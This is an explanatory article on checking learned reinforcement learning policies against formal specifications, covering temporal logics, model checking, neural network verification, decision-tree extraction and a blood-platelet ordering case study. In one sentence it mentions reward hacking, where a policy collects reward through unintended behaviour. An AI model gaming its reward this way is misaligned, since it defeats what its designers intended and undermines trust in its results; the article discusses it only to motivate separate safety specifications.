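# Checking learned reinforcement learning policies against specifications: model checking and manual inspection

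## Learned policies, specifications and two ways of checking them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and reward. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, control robot arms and order blood for hospitals.

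No programmer wrote that rule, so no document lists what the policy may and may not do. Anyone who wants to use it where mistakes have serious consequences has to find out afterwards whether it keeps to the constraints that matter. People can do this by manual inspection, which means reading the policy, watching it run, studying explanations of it or reviewing its decisions one by one. A computer can also check the policy against a precise statement of the constraint, which is called automated verification. The best-known form of automated verification is model checking, an exhaustive check of a mathematical model.

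### Policies, models and rewards

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns numbers to states and actions, and labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states that a constraint refers to.

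*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a paper about a tool for checking learned policies, gives a toy MDP small enough to work through by hand. It has a start state, a middle state and two end states labelled "goal" and "empty". In the start state, the agent has two actions. Action A leads to the middle state with probability 0.7 and straight to the goal with probability 0.3. Action B leads to the middle state with probability 0.4 and to "empty" with probability 0.6. The middle state has one action, which leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to "empty" with probability 0.2.

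The probability of ending at "empty" depends on the choice between A and B in the start state. A policy fixes this choice, leaving only states and transition probabilities, which form the induced Markov chain. If Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and π(s) is the action that policy π takes in s, then the chain moves from s to s′ with probability Tr(s, π(s), s′). The probability of ending at "empty" is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 under A and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 under B.

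Training aims at something else, the expected sum of rewards:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that in the toy model the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The policy that picks A then earns 0.86 on average, the highest value possible. Training that produces this policy has fully succeeded, but the agent still ends at "empty" in about one run out of seven.

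A sum also lets gains in one place offset harm in another. For example, a delivery robot might earn one point per step for 200 steps and lose 50 points if it collides with something. A fast policy that collides once in every hundred runs averages 199.5 points, while a careful policy that never collides but gives up one point on the way averages 199, so training will favour the fast one. A heavy enough penalty would reverse the order, but the designer would have to know in advance how heavy to make it, and still could not tell from the score alone how often the robot collides.

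Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) write in *COOL-MC*, the paper that introduced the tool, that rewards usually cannot express complex safety requirements and that it is hard to tell whether training has gone on long enough. A policy may also collect reward through behaviour that its designer never intended, which is called reward hacking. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give this as one reason for stating requirements separately from the reward.

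### Writing a constraint down

Such a separate statement is a specification. People usually write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It combines labels on states, which are true or false at each moment, with the ordinary connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"). Four more operators describe when statements hold. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any statements.

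| Operator | Written | Also written | Holds on a run when |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | X φ | ○ φ | φ holds in the next state |
| eventually | F φ | ◇ φ | φ holds now or in some later state |
| always | G φ | □ φ | φ holds now and in every later state |
| until | φ U ψ | φ 𝒰 ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds in every state before that |

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, uses these operators to describe single runs. Traffic lights give an everyday case, which Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) uses to explain the subject. The north–south light and the east–west light must never be green together:

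G ¬(north_green ∧ east_green)

Every waiting car should also eventually get a green light, which is written G (waiting → F green). Operators can nest like this to any depth.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a probability in front of a statement about runs. If one step of the model lasts a second, a traffic engineer could require that a car that has just arrived gets a green light within a minute at least 98 per cent of the time:

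P≥0.98 [ F≤60 green ]

The small "≤60" limits "eventually" to the next 60 steps. A formula with P=? in place of the threshold returns the probability itself. In the toy model, P=? [ F empty ] is 0.14 for the policy that picks A, so that policy satisfies P≤0.2 [ F empty ] and violates P≤0.1 [ F empty ]. For an MDP without a policy, a formula with a threshold is a much stronger requirement because it must hold under every possible policy. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) read P≥0.8 [ F≤10 goal ] as meaning that a robot on a grid reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, whichever policy controls it.

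Signal temporal logic (STL) handles speeds, distances and other quantities that vary continuously. It replaces true-or-false labels with thresholds and puts time windows on the operators. For example, G[0,10] (distance ≥ 2) requires a distance of at least two metres throughout the first ten seconds. STL formulas also yield a margin, called robustness, which lets a tester tell a near miss from a comfortable pass. If the closest approach is 2.5 metres, the robustness is 0.5, and if it is 1.5 metres, −0.5.

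### Different kinds of claim

An action rule restricts which action the policy may choose in a single state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, which must not choose "forward" whatever small errors its sensors make. A path property constrains whole sequences of states. For the same robot, such a property could require that no run from any permitted starting point ever reaches a collision.

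Action rules and path properties do not imply each other. A robot that always turns away from an obstacle ahead may turn into a corner that it cannot leave without touching a wall, and Marzari and colleagues warn that individually harmless errors can add up over a long run. Conversely, a policy that breaks an action rule only in states it never enters can still avoid collisions in every run. Checking a path property requires a model of the environment, because the property depends on the closed loop, in which the policy and its environment act on each other over time. An action rule can be checked with only the policy and a list or region of inputs.

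Computer scientists also distinguish safety properties, which informally require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction precise in terms of the beginnings of runs. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the violation. With a liveness property, every finite beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. The requirement that the lights are never green together is a safety property, and the requirement that the red light eventually changes is a liveness property.

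The distinction determines what evidence can refute a claim. A finite recording can prove that a safety property fails. Refuting a liveness property can mean proving that a light will stay red forever, which requires a model in which the system can be shown to loop endlessly. Many requirements combine both kinds of property. For "φ until ψ" to be true, φ must hold until ψ does, which is a safety property, and ψ must eventually hold, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

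A deadline such as "reach the goal within ten steps" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's test, because after ten steps without the goal the failure is final. Beginners do not expect this, since the deadline sounds like a promise of something good. Deadlines are an exception to the well-known warning, repeated in the newsletter Computer Things, that a system which does nothing satisfies every safety property. A motionless robot satisfies "never collide" but misses its deadline. The warning is still useful for prohibitions, which a policy can satisfy merely because the situation they govern never arises (vacuous satisfaction).

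Claims also differ in how they treat improbable runs. "No run collides" allows no exceptions, so a single colliding run, however improbable, refutes it. "At most one run in a thousand collides" allows some collisions. Even a claim that something happens with probability 1 is weaker than a claim that it happens on every run. A fair coin tossed forever will eventually come up heads with probability 1, although an endless run of tails is possible. A calculated probability also differs from an estimated one. The 0.14 in the toy model is exact for that model, whereas simulating the same chain a thousand times would give a number near 0.14 with a margin of error.

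### Inspection by people

Reading is the most direct form of manual inspection. It works when the policy is a table, a small decision tree or a short program, because the reader can check every case against an action rule. Path properties are harder to check this way, since the reader has to work out where each action leads. Most current policies are neural networks, which consist of unnamed numbers. Two neighbouring layers of 256 units have 65,536 weights between them. There is little reason to expect someone reading a network to find a larger share of defects than reviewers find in ordinary program code, which is written for people to read. Katoen (2007), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on model checking, quotes detection rates for code review of between 31 and 93 per cent of defects, with a median of about 60, and adds that subtle errors are hard to catch.

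An observer can check a policy without examining its weights by watching the agent act in a simulator, on video or in the field. This shows the closed loop, including how one decision affects the next. The check is limited by which runs the observer watches. A fault that appears once in ten thousand runs will probably not be among the twenty that somebody has time to watch.

Explanations are meant to summarize what a policy does. Global explanations describe its behaviour as a whole, and local explanations concern its decision in one state. Gross describes several techniques. Feature pruning disconnects one input from the network, and the resulting change in behaviour shows how much the policy relied on that input. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input across many situations and records how often the chosen action changes. Counterfactual replacement swaps one action for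 another wherever the policy chooses it, to find out what that action contributed. With these techniques, a computer does the calculation and a person draws the conclusion, which can be wrong. For example, a person might see that a policy relies on the fuel gauge and wrongly conclude that it refuels in time.

A reviewer can also judge single decisions, for example by asking whether the dose a policy chose is reasonable for the patient's condition. This requires an expert but no formula. An experienced doctor may object to a dose for a reason that nobody thought to put into a specification, which no automated check can do. However, the expert sees only a sample of decisions, usually one at a time and without what follows.

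### Verification by computer

Model checking takes a finite model and a temporal-logic formula and determines systematically whether the formula holds. If a constraint on all runs fails, the tool can usually return a counterexample, a specific run on which things go wrong. For PCTL the work is largely arithmetic. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching "empty" from state s. It is 1 at "empty" itself, 0 at any state from which "empty" is out of reach, and everywhere else it is the average over the next states:

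x(s) = Σ Tr(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′

In the toy model this gives 0.2 for the middle state and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14 for the start. Real tools solve the same equations for many states at once. To check a general LTL formula, they first translate it into a small machine that tracks how much of the formula a run has fulfilled, and then analyse the model and the machine together. Size is the main obstacle, because each feature multiplies the number of states. Ten features with ten values each make ten billion states. A fixed policy helps, because the tool can build the induced Markov chain from only the states the policy reaches.

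Neural network verification drops the environment and examines the network as a function f. The claim has the form

if x ∈ 𝒳, then f(x) ∈ 𝒴

where 𝒳 is a region of inputs and 𝒴 the set of permitted outputs. An action rule fits this form well. A network with continuous inputs has infinitely many of them in any region, so trying them one after another is hopeless. Some tools translate the network and the negated rule into constraints and let a solver search for an input that breaks the rule. Others push bounds through the network layer by layer, which is faster but coarser. Take an input x between 0 and 1 that two hidden units both copy, and an output that subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0. Bounds that treat the two copies separately only show that it lies between −1 and 1, too wide to prove that it stays below 0.6. If the tool splits the region at x = 0.5, the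 bounds in each half shrink to −0.5 and 0.5, and the proof goes through. Larger networks may need an enormous number of such splits.

The rule is proved if the computed range lies entirely inside the permitted set. If the range lies partly outside, the result is inconclusive, because the excess may come from the coarse bounds alone. The formal definition in Marzari and colleagues reports a violation only when the whole range is unsafe, so the absence of a reported violation does not prove safety. A proof about f also does not establish what happens over time. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) does not cover closed-loop safety.

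For systems that move continuously, such as vehicles and robots, some methods check the policy together with its environment without dividing the environment into separate states. Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes, for each successive time interval, a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop could be in. If these sets never touch the unsafe region, no actual trajectory does. However, approximation errors accumulate, and after enough steps the sets may become too large to prove safety. Another approach is to find a certificate of safety called a barrier function, which assigns a number to each state. The number is positive in every unsafe state and can never rise from below zero to above zero as the system moves, so a system that starts below zero always stays safe. If the barrier function is itself a trained network, that network needs to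 be verified too.

Simulation is a third option beside inspection and proof. A program runs the policy many times and automatically checks each run against the specification, so it can check far more runs than a human observer could. In falsification, the program searches for a run that fails, often by steering towards low STL robustness. Any failure it finds is a real failure of the simulated system, but as Manganaris and colleagues point out, a search that finds none does not guarantee that the policy meets the specification. Random sampling allows statistical model checking, which gives weaker assurance than proof. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes its results as approximate answers with statistical guarantees of their accuracy. If 3,000 independent runs contain no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below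 about one in a thousand. This is far from enough to show that a policy meets a constraint that tolerates one failure in ten million.

### What a verdict is worth

A verification method is sound if the specification holds whenever the method reports that it does. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, without returning "unknown" or raising a false alarm. Liu and colleagues define the terms in roughly this way and add termination, the requirement that the method finish after finitely many steps. The 2024 paper *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* treats the requirement that counterexamples be genuine as part of soundness, while Liu and colleagues treat it as part of completeness.

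It is easy to make a method sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. A program that returns "unknown" for everything is sound, and one that returns "holds" for everything meets Liu and colleagues' definition of completeness. A method that uses coarse bounds without splitting is sound but incomplete. An exact solver can be both sound and complete in theory, but still run out of time or memory on a large network. Testing is an unsound way to approve policies, and so is manual inspection, because a reviewer can always overlook a fault.

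Even a sound and complete method proves something only about a model and a specification. Katoen writes that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system". If the real probability in the toy example were 0.5 instead of the model's 0.2, a correct calculation would still give the wrong answer for the real system. Real environments also change over time and contain disturbances that nobody modelled. The policy in use may also differ from the one verified, because verification typically assumes exact arithmetic, while the installed network rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this difference to make verifiers that are sound in theory give wrong results.

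A check needs a specification as well as a policy. Katoen distinguishes verification, checking that "we are building the thing right", from validation, checking that it is the right thing. A model checker given the formula "never collide" will not report that the robot should also deliver its parcels, so a person still has to notice the missing requirement.

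## Policies small enough to read in full: tables and decision trees

The toy model above contains only one real decision, between actions A and B in the start state, so a policy for it fits on one line: "in the start state, choose A". Reading this line is enough to prove the action rule "never choose B in the start state", because there are no other cases. The proof does not use the model's transition probabilities, so it holds even if those are wrong.

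As shown above, this policy violates P≤0.1 [ F empty ], but a reader can't tell that from the line alone. The reader must also know the transition probabilities and solve the model checker's equations, one for each state.

| State | Equation if the policy picks A | Value | Equation if the policy picks B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | x(goal) = 0 | 0 | the same | 0 |
| empty | x(empty) = 1 | 1 | the same | 1 |
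| middle | x(middle) = 0.8 · x(goal) + 0.2 · x(empty) | 0.2 | the same | 0.2 |
| start | x(start) = 0.7 · x(middle) + 0.3 · x(goal) | 0.14 | x(start) = 0.4 · x(middle) + 0.6 · x(empty) | 0.68 |

More training cannot bring the risk down to 0.1, because A and B are the only options and a policy that chooses between them at random has a risk between 0.14 and 0.68. The only remaining choices are to change the task or accept a higher limit.

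Simple substitution works here because the toy model has no loops. Suppose the middle state led back to the start with probability 0.5, to the goal with 0.4 and to "empty" with 0.1. Under A, x(middle) = 0.5 · x(start) + 0.1 and x(start) = 0.7 · x(middle), so each value depends on the other. Solving the two equations together gives x(start) = 0.07 / 0.65, or about 0.108. Model checkers often approximate such solutions by setting the unknown values to 0 and repeatedly recomputing them from the equations. In this example, x(start) goes from 0.070 to 0.0945 to 0.103 and on towards 0.108. A tool that stopped after the second round would wrongly report that the policy meets the limit of 0.1. Some tools therefore also compute an upper bound that falls towards the same value.

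### Proving a path property by hand

For some policies, a person can prove a path property without solving any equations, usually by finding an invariant. This is a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every transition that can occur under the policy, and is false in every forbidden state. If one exists, no run reaches a forbidden state.

Take a delivery robot in a corridor of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9, with a charger at square 0. A full battery holds 20 units and each step uses one. The robot starts at the charger with a full battery and follows three rules:

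- At the charger with less than a full battery, recharge fully.
- Otherwise, step outward if there is a square further out and the battery holds at least two units more than the number of the current square.
- In all other cases, step back towards the charger.

The robot must never run out of power away from the charger. If p is its square and b its remaining charge, the invariant is b ≥ p, which means that it always has enough charge to get home. This is true at the start (b = 20, p = 0) and false in the forbidden states (b = 0, p ≥ 1). Recharging gives b = 20 and p = 0 again. The robot steps outward only when b ≥ p + 2, so b is still at least p after the step lowers b by one and raises p by one. A step back lowers both by one, so every move preserves the invariant and the robot never reaches a forbidden state.

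These few cases cover all 210 combinations of square and charge, and they would cover a corridor of any length. The proof is short because the policy consists of three rules. Training is more likely to produce a table of 210 separately learned rows, so the reader must check each of the 165 rows in which b ≥ p. A single exception, such as "step outward" at square 5 with five units left, can strand the robot. Without randomness, the robot repeats the same round trip through 21 states, and the reader can follow that trip once instead of checking every row. If the wheels can slip, each row leads to several next states, and following one trip is no longer enough. The invariant also fails, because the robot sometimes stands on square 9 with exactly nine units, and one slip on the way back leaves it stranded.

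A limit on a probability also has a proof of this kind. The proof assigns each state a nonnegative number, which must be at least 1 for forbidden states. If every other state's number is at least the probability-weighted average of its next states' numbers, then the start state's number is an upper bound on the probability of failure. In the toy model, 0.15 for the start, 0.2 for the middle, 0 for the goal and 1 for "empty" meet these conditions, since 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 is below 0.15. Checking such numbers is easier than finding them, but it still takes one calculation per state.

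### Learned tables

The simplest form of Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, produces such a table. The table holds an estimate of future reward for every state and action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. In *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, Raviv and colleagues (2023) used model checkers on tables for Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Their larger grid had 20 by 20 squares. A person could print that policy as 400 arrows and follow them, but when the agent's moves are partly random, calculating the probability of reaching the goal requires solving hundreds of linked equations.

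At intervals during training, Raviv and colleagues took the best action in each row of the table and used a model checker to test whether the resulting policy reached the goal from every permitted start. If it did not, they fed the counterexample back into training. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the probability of eventually reaching the goal, written P=? [ F goal ]. This probability was almost zero for policies trained without the counterexamples and considerably higher for those trained with them, though none of the plotted values is above 0.5. Because PRISM calculates these probabilities, the improvement cannot come from lucky test runs, but it could still depend on how a particular training session went.

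### From a neural network to a decision tree

A table can't list every input when the inputs are continuous. A decision tree can handle such inputs and still be readable. It is a set of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball's height below 5?", arranged so that the answers lead to a leaf with an action. To check an action rule, a reader looks at the action in every leaf that an input covered by the rule could reach.

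Good trees are hard to learn directly from rewards. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its decisions. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the task and obtain estimates Q(s, a) of the total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the network afterwards.
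2. Run the network and record the states it visits, with the action it chooses in each.
3. Give each state the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the expected total reward under the network and the second term is the value of the worst action. Draw a new data set in which states appear in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to this data set with a standard algorithm.
5. Run the tree, record the states it visits and look up what the network would do in each of them. Add these examples to the data and return to step 3.
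6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in tests.

Step 5 is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake reaches states that the network never entered, and it needs examples of how to recover. The weights in step 3 make the tree accurate where mistakes lose the most reward. If the worst action loses 100 points in one state and 1 point in another, the first state gets 100 times the weight.

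Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which plain agreement with the network is a misleading target. The best policy walks left and steps down just before the end to collect a prize. Always walking left matches this policy almost everywhere but earns nothing. A policy that always walks right collects a prize nearly as large at the other end, despite disagreeing with the best policy almost everywhere. The weighting also keeps trees small. VIPER achieved a perfect score in the Atari game Pong with a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), compared with 7,967 for an older method without the weights.

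### What VIPER's authors proved

Bastani and colleagues' most complete proof concerns a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves) from a network that, according to their poster, had 600 neurons. Both the tree and the network played perfectly when tested. The specification was that the paddle never misses the ball.

The state consists of five continuous numbers: the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the paddle's position. Nobody can list all the states, so Bastani and colleagues used the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. A ball the paddle misses never comes back, so the game never ends if the invariant always holds. The limit of 40 is twice the screen height of 20, divided by an assumed minimum vertical speed of 1. The proof also assumes no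 friction and perfect bounces.

Within each region of the state space, the ball's movement and the tree's decisions follow linear formulas, so the solver Z3 can search for a starting state from which the ball fails to return. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues examined this run by hand and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, and Z3 then proved that the new tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also solved the problem. Each verification took under five seconds.

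A reviewer also found an error by reading the written proof (NeurIPS reviews of the paper, 2018). The printed formula for the ball's movement joins the rules for different regions with "or" instead of "and", which makes it true for almost any movement. With this formula, Z3 would have found false counterexamples even after the repair, so the program probably used the correct one.

The other results are more limited. For cart-pole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, a tree with a single test got a perfect score. Using a linear approximation of the physics, Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree never loses. Instead, they calculated how far the inputs could change at five randomly chosen states without changing the tree's action, which took under three seconds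 per state. For a neural network, a verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour.

### Which policy the proof covers

All of these proofs are about a tree, which is a different policy from the network it was trained to imitate. VIPER compares the two only in the states it records, and even a small rate of disagreement matters over a long run. If two policies choose the same action 99 per cent of the time and their disagreements are independent, they differ at least once in about 87 per cent of 200-step runs. After the first difference, the runs can pass through different states.

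Faults do not carry over from the tree to the network either. The network did not have the fault that Z3 found in the tree for simplified Pong, but Bastani and colleagues write that they "have no way of knowing" whether it had others. To apply the tree's proof to the network, they would have to show that both choose the same action in every state that matters, which requires verifying the network. It is simpler to deploy the tree instead.

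A simple policy can agree with a network in most states and still be a poor guide to what the network does over a whole task. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extracted simple policies from a network that controls a spacecraft in the game LunarLander. A tree that agreed with the network in 78 per cent of states earned 45.6 per cent of its score, while a set of linear formulas that agreed in 73 per cent of states earned almost twice the network's score.

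### Extracted policies that only a computer can check

An extracted policy can be finite but still unreadable. Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, divide the state space into small boxes and assign each box one action. They sample five states in the box and use the action the network chooses in at least four of them, resampling if there is none. For continuous actions, they use the average. They then compute which states can be reached from each box and expand that region to whole boxes. The resulting model includes every real run but may also include impossible ones. A property proved on the model therefore holds for the extracted policy, but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

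| System | Boxes in the model | Property | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 1.2 million | Its speed is above 0.01 whenever it is at position 0.2 | proved | 2,687 |
| Car on a hill | 1.2 million | It eventually passes position 0.5 | proved | 2,691 |
| Pendulum | 728 | Its angle always stays between −90 and 90 degrees | proved | 5 |
| Pendulum | 728 | After every negative angle, its angular velocity eventually becomes positive | not proved | 6 |
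| Cart with a rotating arm | 1.0 million | Four measurements all stay between −2 and 2 | proved for 24 steps only | 2,731 |
| Four cars in a row | 9,721 | They never collide | proved | 154 |

Jin and colleagues attribute their failure to prove the pendulum property to the added runs. The result for the cart covers only 24 steps because they limited the model to a million boxes. The starting conditions are also narrow. The car on the hill starts within a strip one ten-thousandth of a unit wide.

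Some policies also need memory because the agent cannot observe the whole state. A recurrent neural network stores its memory as continuous numbers, which makes its behaviour hard to verify. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compress this memory into a fixed number of nodes. This produces a finite-state controller, a table that lists the action probabilities and next-node probabilities for each combination of memory node and observation. Combining the controller with the model of the task gives a Markov chain that a model checker can test against limits such as "reach a critical state with probability at most 0.1".

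If the controller fails, Carr and colleagues look at its choices in the states that contributed to the failure. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training there. If the choices are definite, the controller may need more memory nodes to copy the network accurately. This method has produced verified controllers for models with millions of states. It may never find a suitable controller, since the general problem is undecidable, but any controller that passes satisfies the specification in the model. The Markov chain is too large to fit on a page, though a controller with a handful of nodes might.

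### How large a policy can people read?

"Reading" a policy can mean following a single decision or understanding the whole policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, take this distinction from the researcher Zachary Lipton. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, a reader follows ten tests to find the action for one state, but proving a rule about all states can require reading most of the tree's 1,023 tests.

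Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 extracted policies without human readers. They rewrote the policies as step-by-step programs, then used running time to estimate the effort of following one decision and file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees ran faster than neural networks, but some networks had smaller files than trees with a similar number of parameters. None of the extracted policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs, so some tasks may have no policy that is both good and short. *In Search of Trees* (2024), which describes a search for the best small tree, gives the same warning about small trees in general.

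Another approach is to start with a large tree and cut it down. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, remove the nodes that the policy visits least often and undo a cut if the reward drops too far. They reduced a cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. On a version of LunarLander, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5 on average and one with 32 leaves scored 206.4, still above the 200 points at which the task counts as solved. But a tree with 116 leaves scored only 137.9, so reward does not fall steadily as the tree shrinks.

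This kind of pruning is risky because a policy's rarely used branches include those for emergencies, and a test based on average reward may not detect that one is missing. Each pruned tree is also a new policy, so any earlier proof has to be repeated.

User studies have not yet established how large a tree can be before people can no longer check it in full. Ringer and Tokic count leaves and say that user studies are still needed. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a limit of five to nine conditions, but this applies to the length of a single explanation, not to a whole tree. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a decision tree for diabetes risk, and 91 per cent of them got one question right. That result is good for an explanation but too low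 for a proof, because a reader who judged each of 16 leaves correctly with probability 0.91, independently of the others, would get all of them right only 22 per cent of the time.

Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a tree would choose in four situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man. The printed trees are cut to three levels, but the reported scores come from the full trees, so someone who reads a printed tree has not read the whole policy that was scored. The study's questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree first tests feature 13. The values fit the tree in an earlier version of the paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), so the participants probably saw that tree.

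Even a short tree is of little use if readers can't interpret its tests. In Ms. Pac-Man, the 16 features are unnamed outputs of a neural network that processes the screen, so a reader can confirm that feature 13 is above 0.81 without knowing whether a ghost is near. In LunarLander, the tests use physical quantities such as vertical speed, so a reader can check whether the main engine fires when the craft is falling fast.

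In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use several levels of decision trees to explain a shield, a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions while the agent runs. A shield often permits several actions in the same state, which makes a single tree for it too large to read. With several levels, the user reads only a few branches at a time. Suppose a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. A first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres. A second tree allows only braking because the distance is under five metres. If the user asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed, a third tree shows that it would be at position 5 after one step, and that even braking from there would end in a collision. The safety guarantee comes from a model checker that has calculated the risk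 of every action in every state.

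## Ordering blood platelets: exact probabilities from a model checker

Hospitals need blood platelets to treat cancer patients and people with severe bleeding. Platelets come only from voluntary donors and expire after about five days, so a blood bank has to order enough to avoid running out without ordering so many that some are thrown away. Gross trained a neural network to decide how much to order each day, then used a model checker to calculate how often its decisions let the stock run out. The toy model in the previous sections comes from the same paper, but this policy is a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, which is too large for anyone to read.

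### The ordering problem

The model follows earlier work by Haijema and colleagues on a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands, where demand is about 144 pools of platelets a week. To stay small, the model counts in units of four pools, and the store holds at most 30 units. A state consists of eight numbers:

- the day of the week
- the stock, as five numbers, one for each remaining shelf life from one to five days
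- the size of today's order, which arrives the next morning
- the phase, which shows whether the order or the day's demand comes next

On weekdays, the policy chooses an order of 0 to 30 units, provided that stock plus the order does not exceed 30. It cannot order at weekends. Demand then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of a demand of k units is proportional to λᵏ/k!. The average λ ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The model leaves out demand above 20 units and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

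Suppose the store holds six units on Tuesday, two on their last day and four with three days left, and the policy orders seven. If demand is five, the bank issues the two oldest units and three of the others. One unit remains, seven arrive, and Wednesday starts with eight. If demand is zero, two units expire and Wednesday starts with eleven. If demand is twelve, the bank is six units short and Wednesday starts with seven. The 21 possible levels of demand lead to only five states, because a demand of six or more always empties the store and a demand of two or less leaves the four newer units untouched.

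During training, the agent lost five points for each unit of unmet demand and one point for each expired unit. Gross trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for 25,000 simulated runs of up to 200 steps. Each day takes two steps, so a full run covers 100 days. The best average score was −47.13, which could come from about nine units of unmet demand, about 47 expired units or a mixture of the two.

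### How COOL-MC builds the Markov chain

Gross's tool, COOL-MC, does not analyse the network's weights. It asks the network for its action in one state after another:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give the state to the network and record the action it chooses.
3. Look up every state that can follow this action in the model, and add these states to the chain with their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state. Skip states that are already in the chain and states that settle the question, such as an empty store.
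5. When no new states turn up, pass the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

The tool works for networks of any size or design because it uses only their outputs. Gross also applied it to sepsis treatment in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026).

The main question is P=? [ F≤200 empty ], the probability that the store is empty at some point within 200 steps. The equations are those of the toy model with a step limit k added: xₖ(s) is 1 for every empty state, and for every other state x₀(s) = 0 and

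xₖ(s) = Σ Tr(s, π(s), s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

The answer is the initial state's value after 200 rounds. Because the number of rounds is fixed, the checker cannot stop too early. Apart from small rounding errors, the result is exact for the model.

The policy's chain has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions. The full model, which includes every order the policy could have placed, has 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions. The policy therefore reaches about 0.3 per cent of the full model's states.

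The network may also choose an order too large for the store. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) explains that COOL-MC replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order. If the platelet study used this rule, an order for 19 units when only 15 fit would become an order for none. The results would then apply to the network combined with this rule, so a blood bank would need the same rule in its own software.

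### What Storm calculated

| Event within 200 steps (100 days) | Trained policy | Lowest probability any policy can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The store is empty | 2.9% | about 3 in 10 billion |
| The store is full | 1.05% | 0 |
| The store is empty, having never held fewer than 5 units before | 1.5% | not reported |

The policy meets a limit of 5 per cent on the stockout probability. If the risk stays the same from one period of 100 days to the next, about one year in ten will have at least one stockout. The policy's risk over 100 days is about 90 million times the lowest possible, which a check against the 5 per cent limit would not reveal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained policy, because Storm minimized the stockout risk without regard to expired units, and the policy that achieves the minimum may waste a lot of blood.

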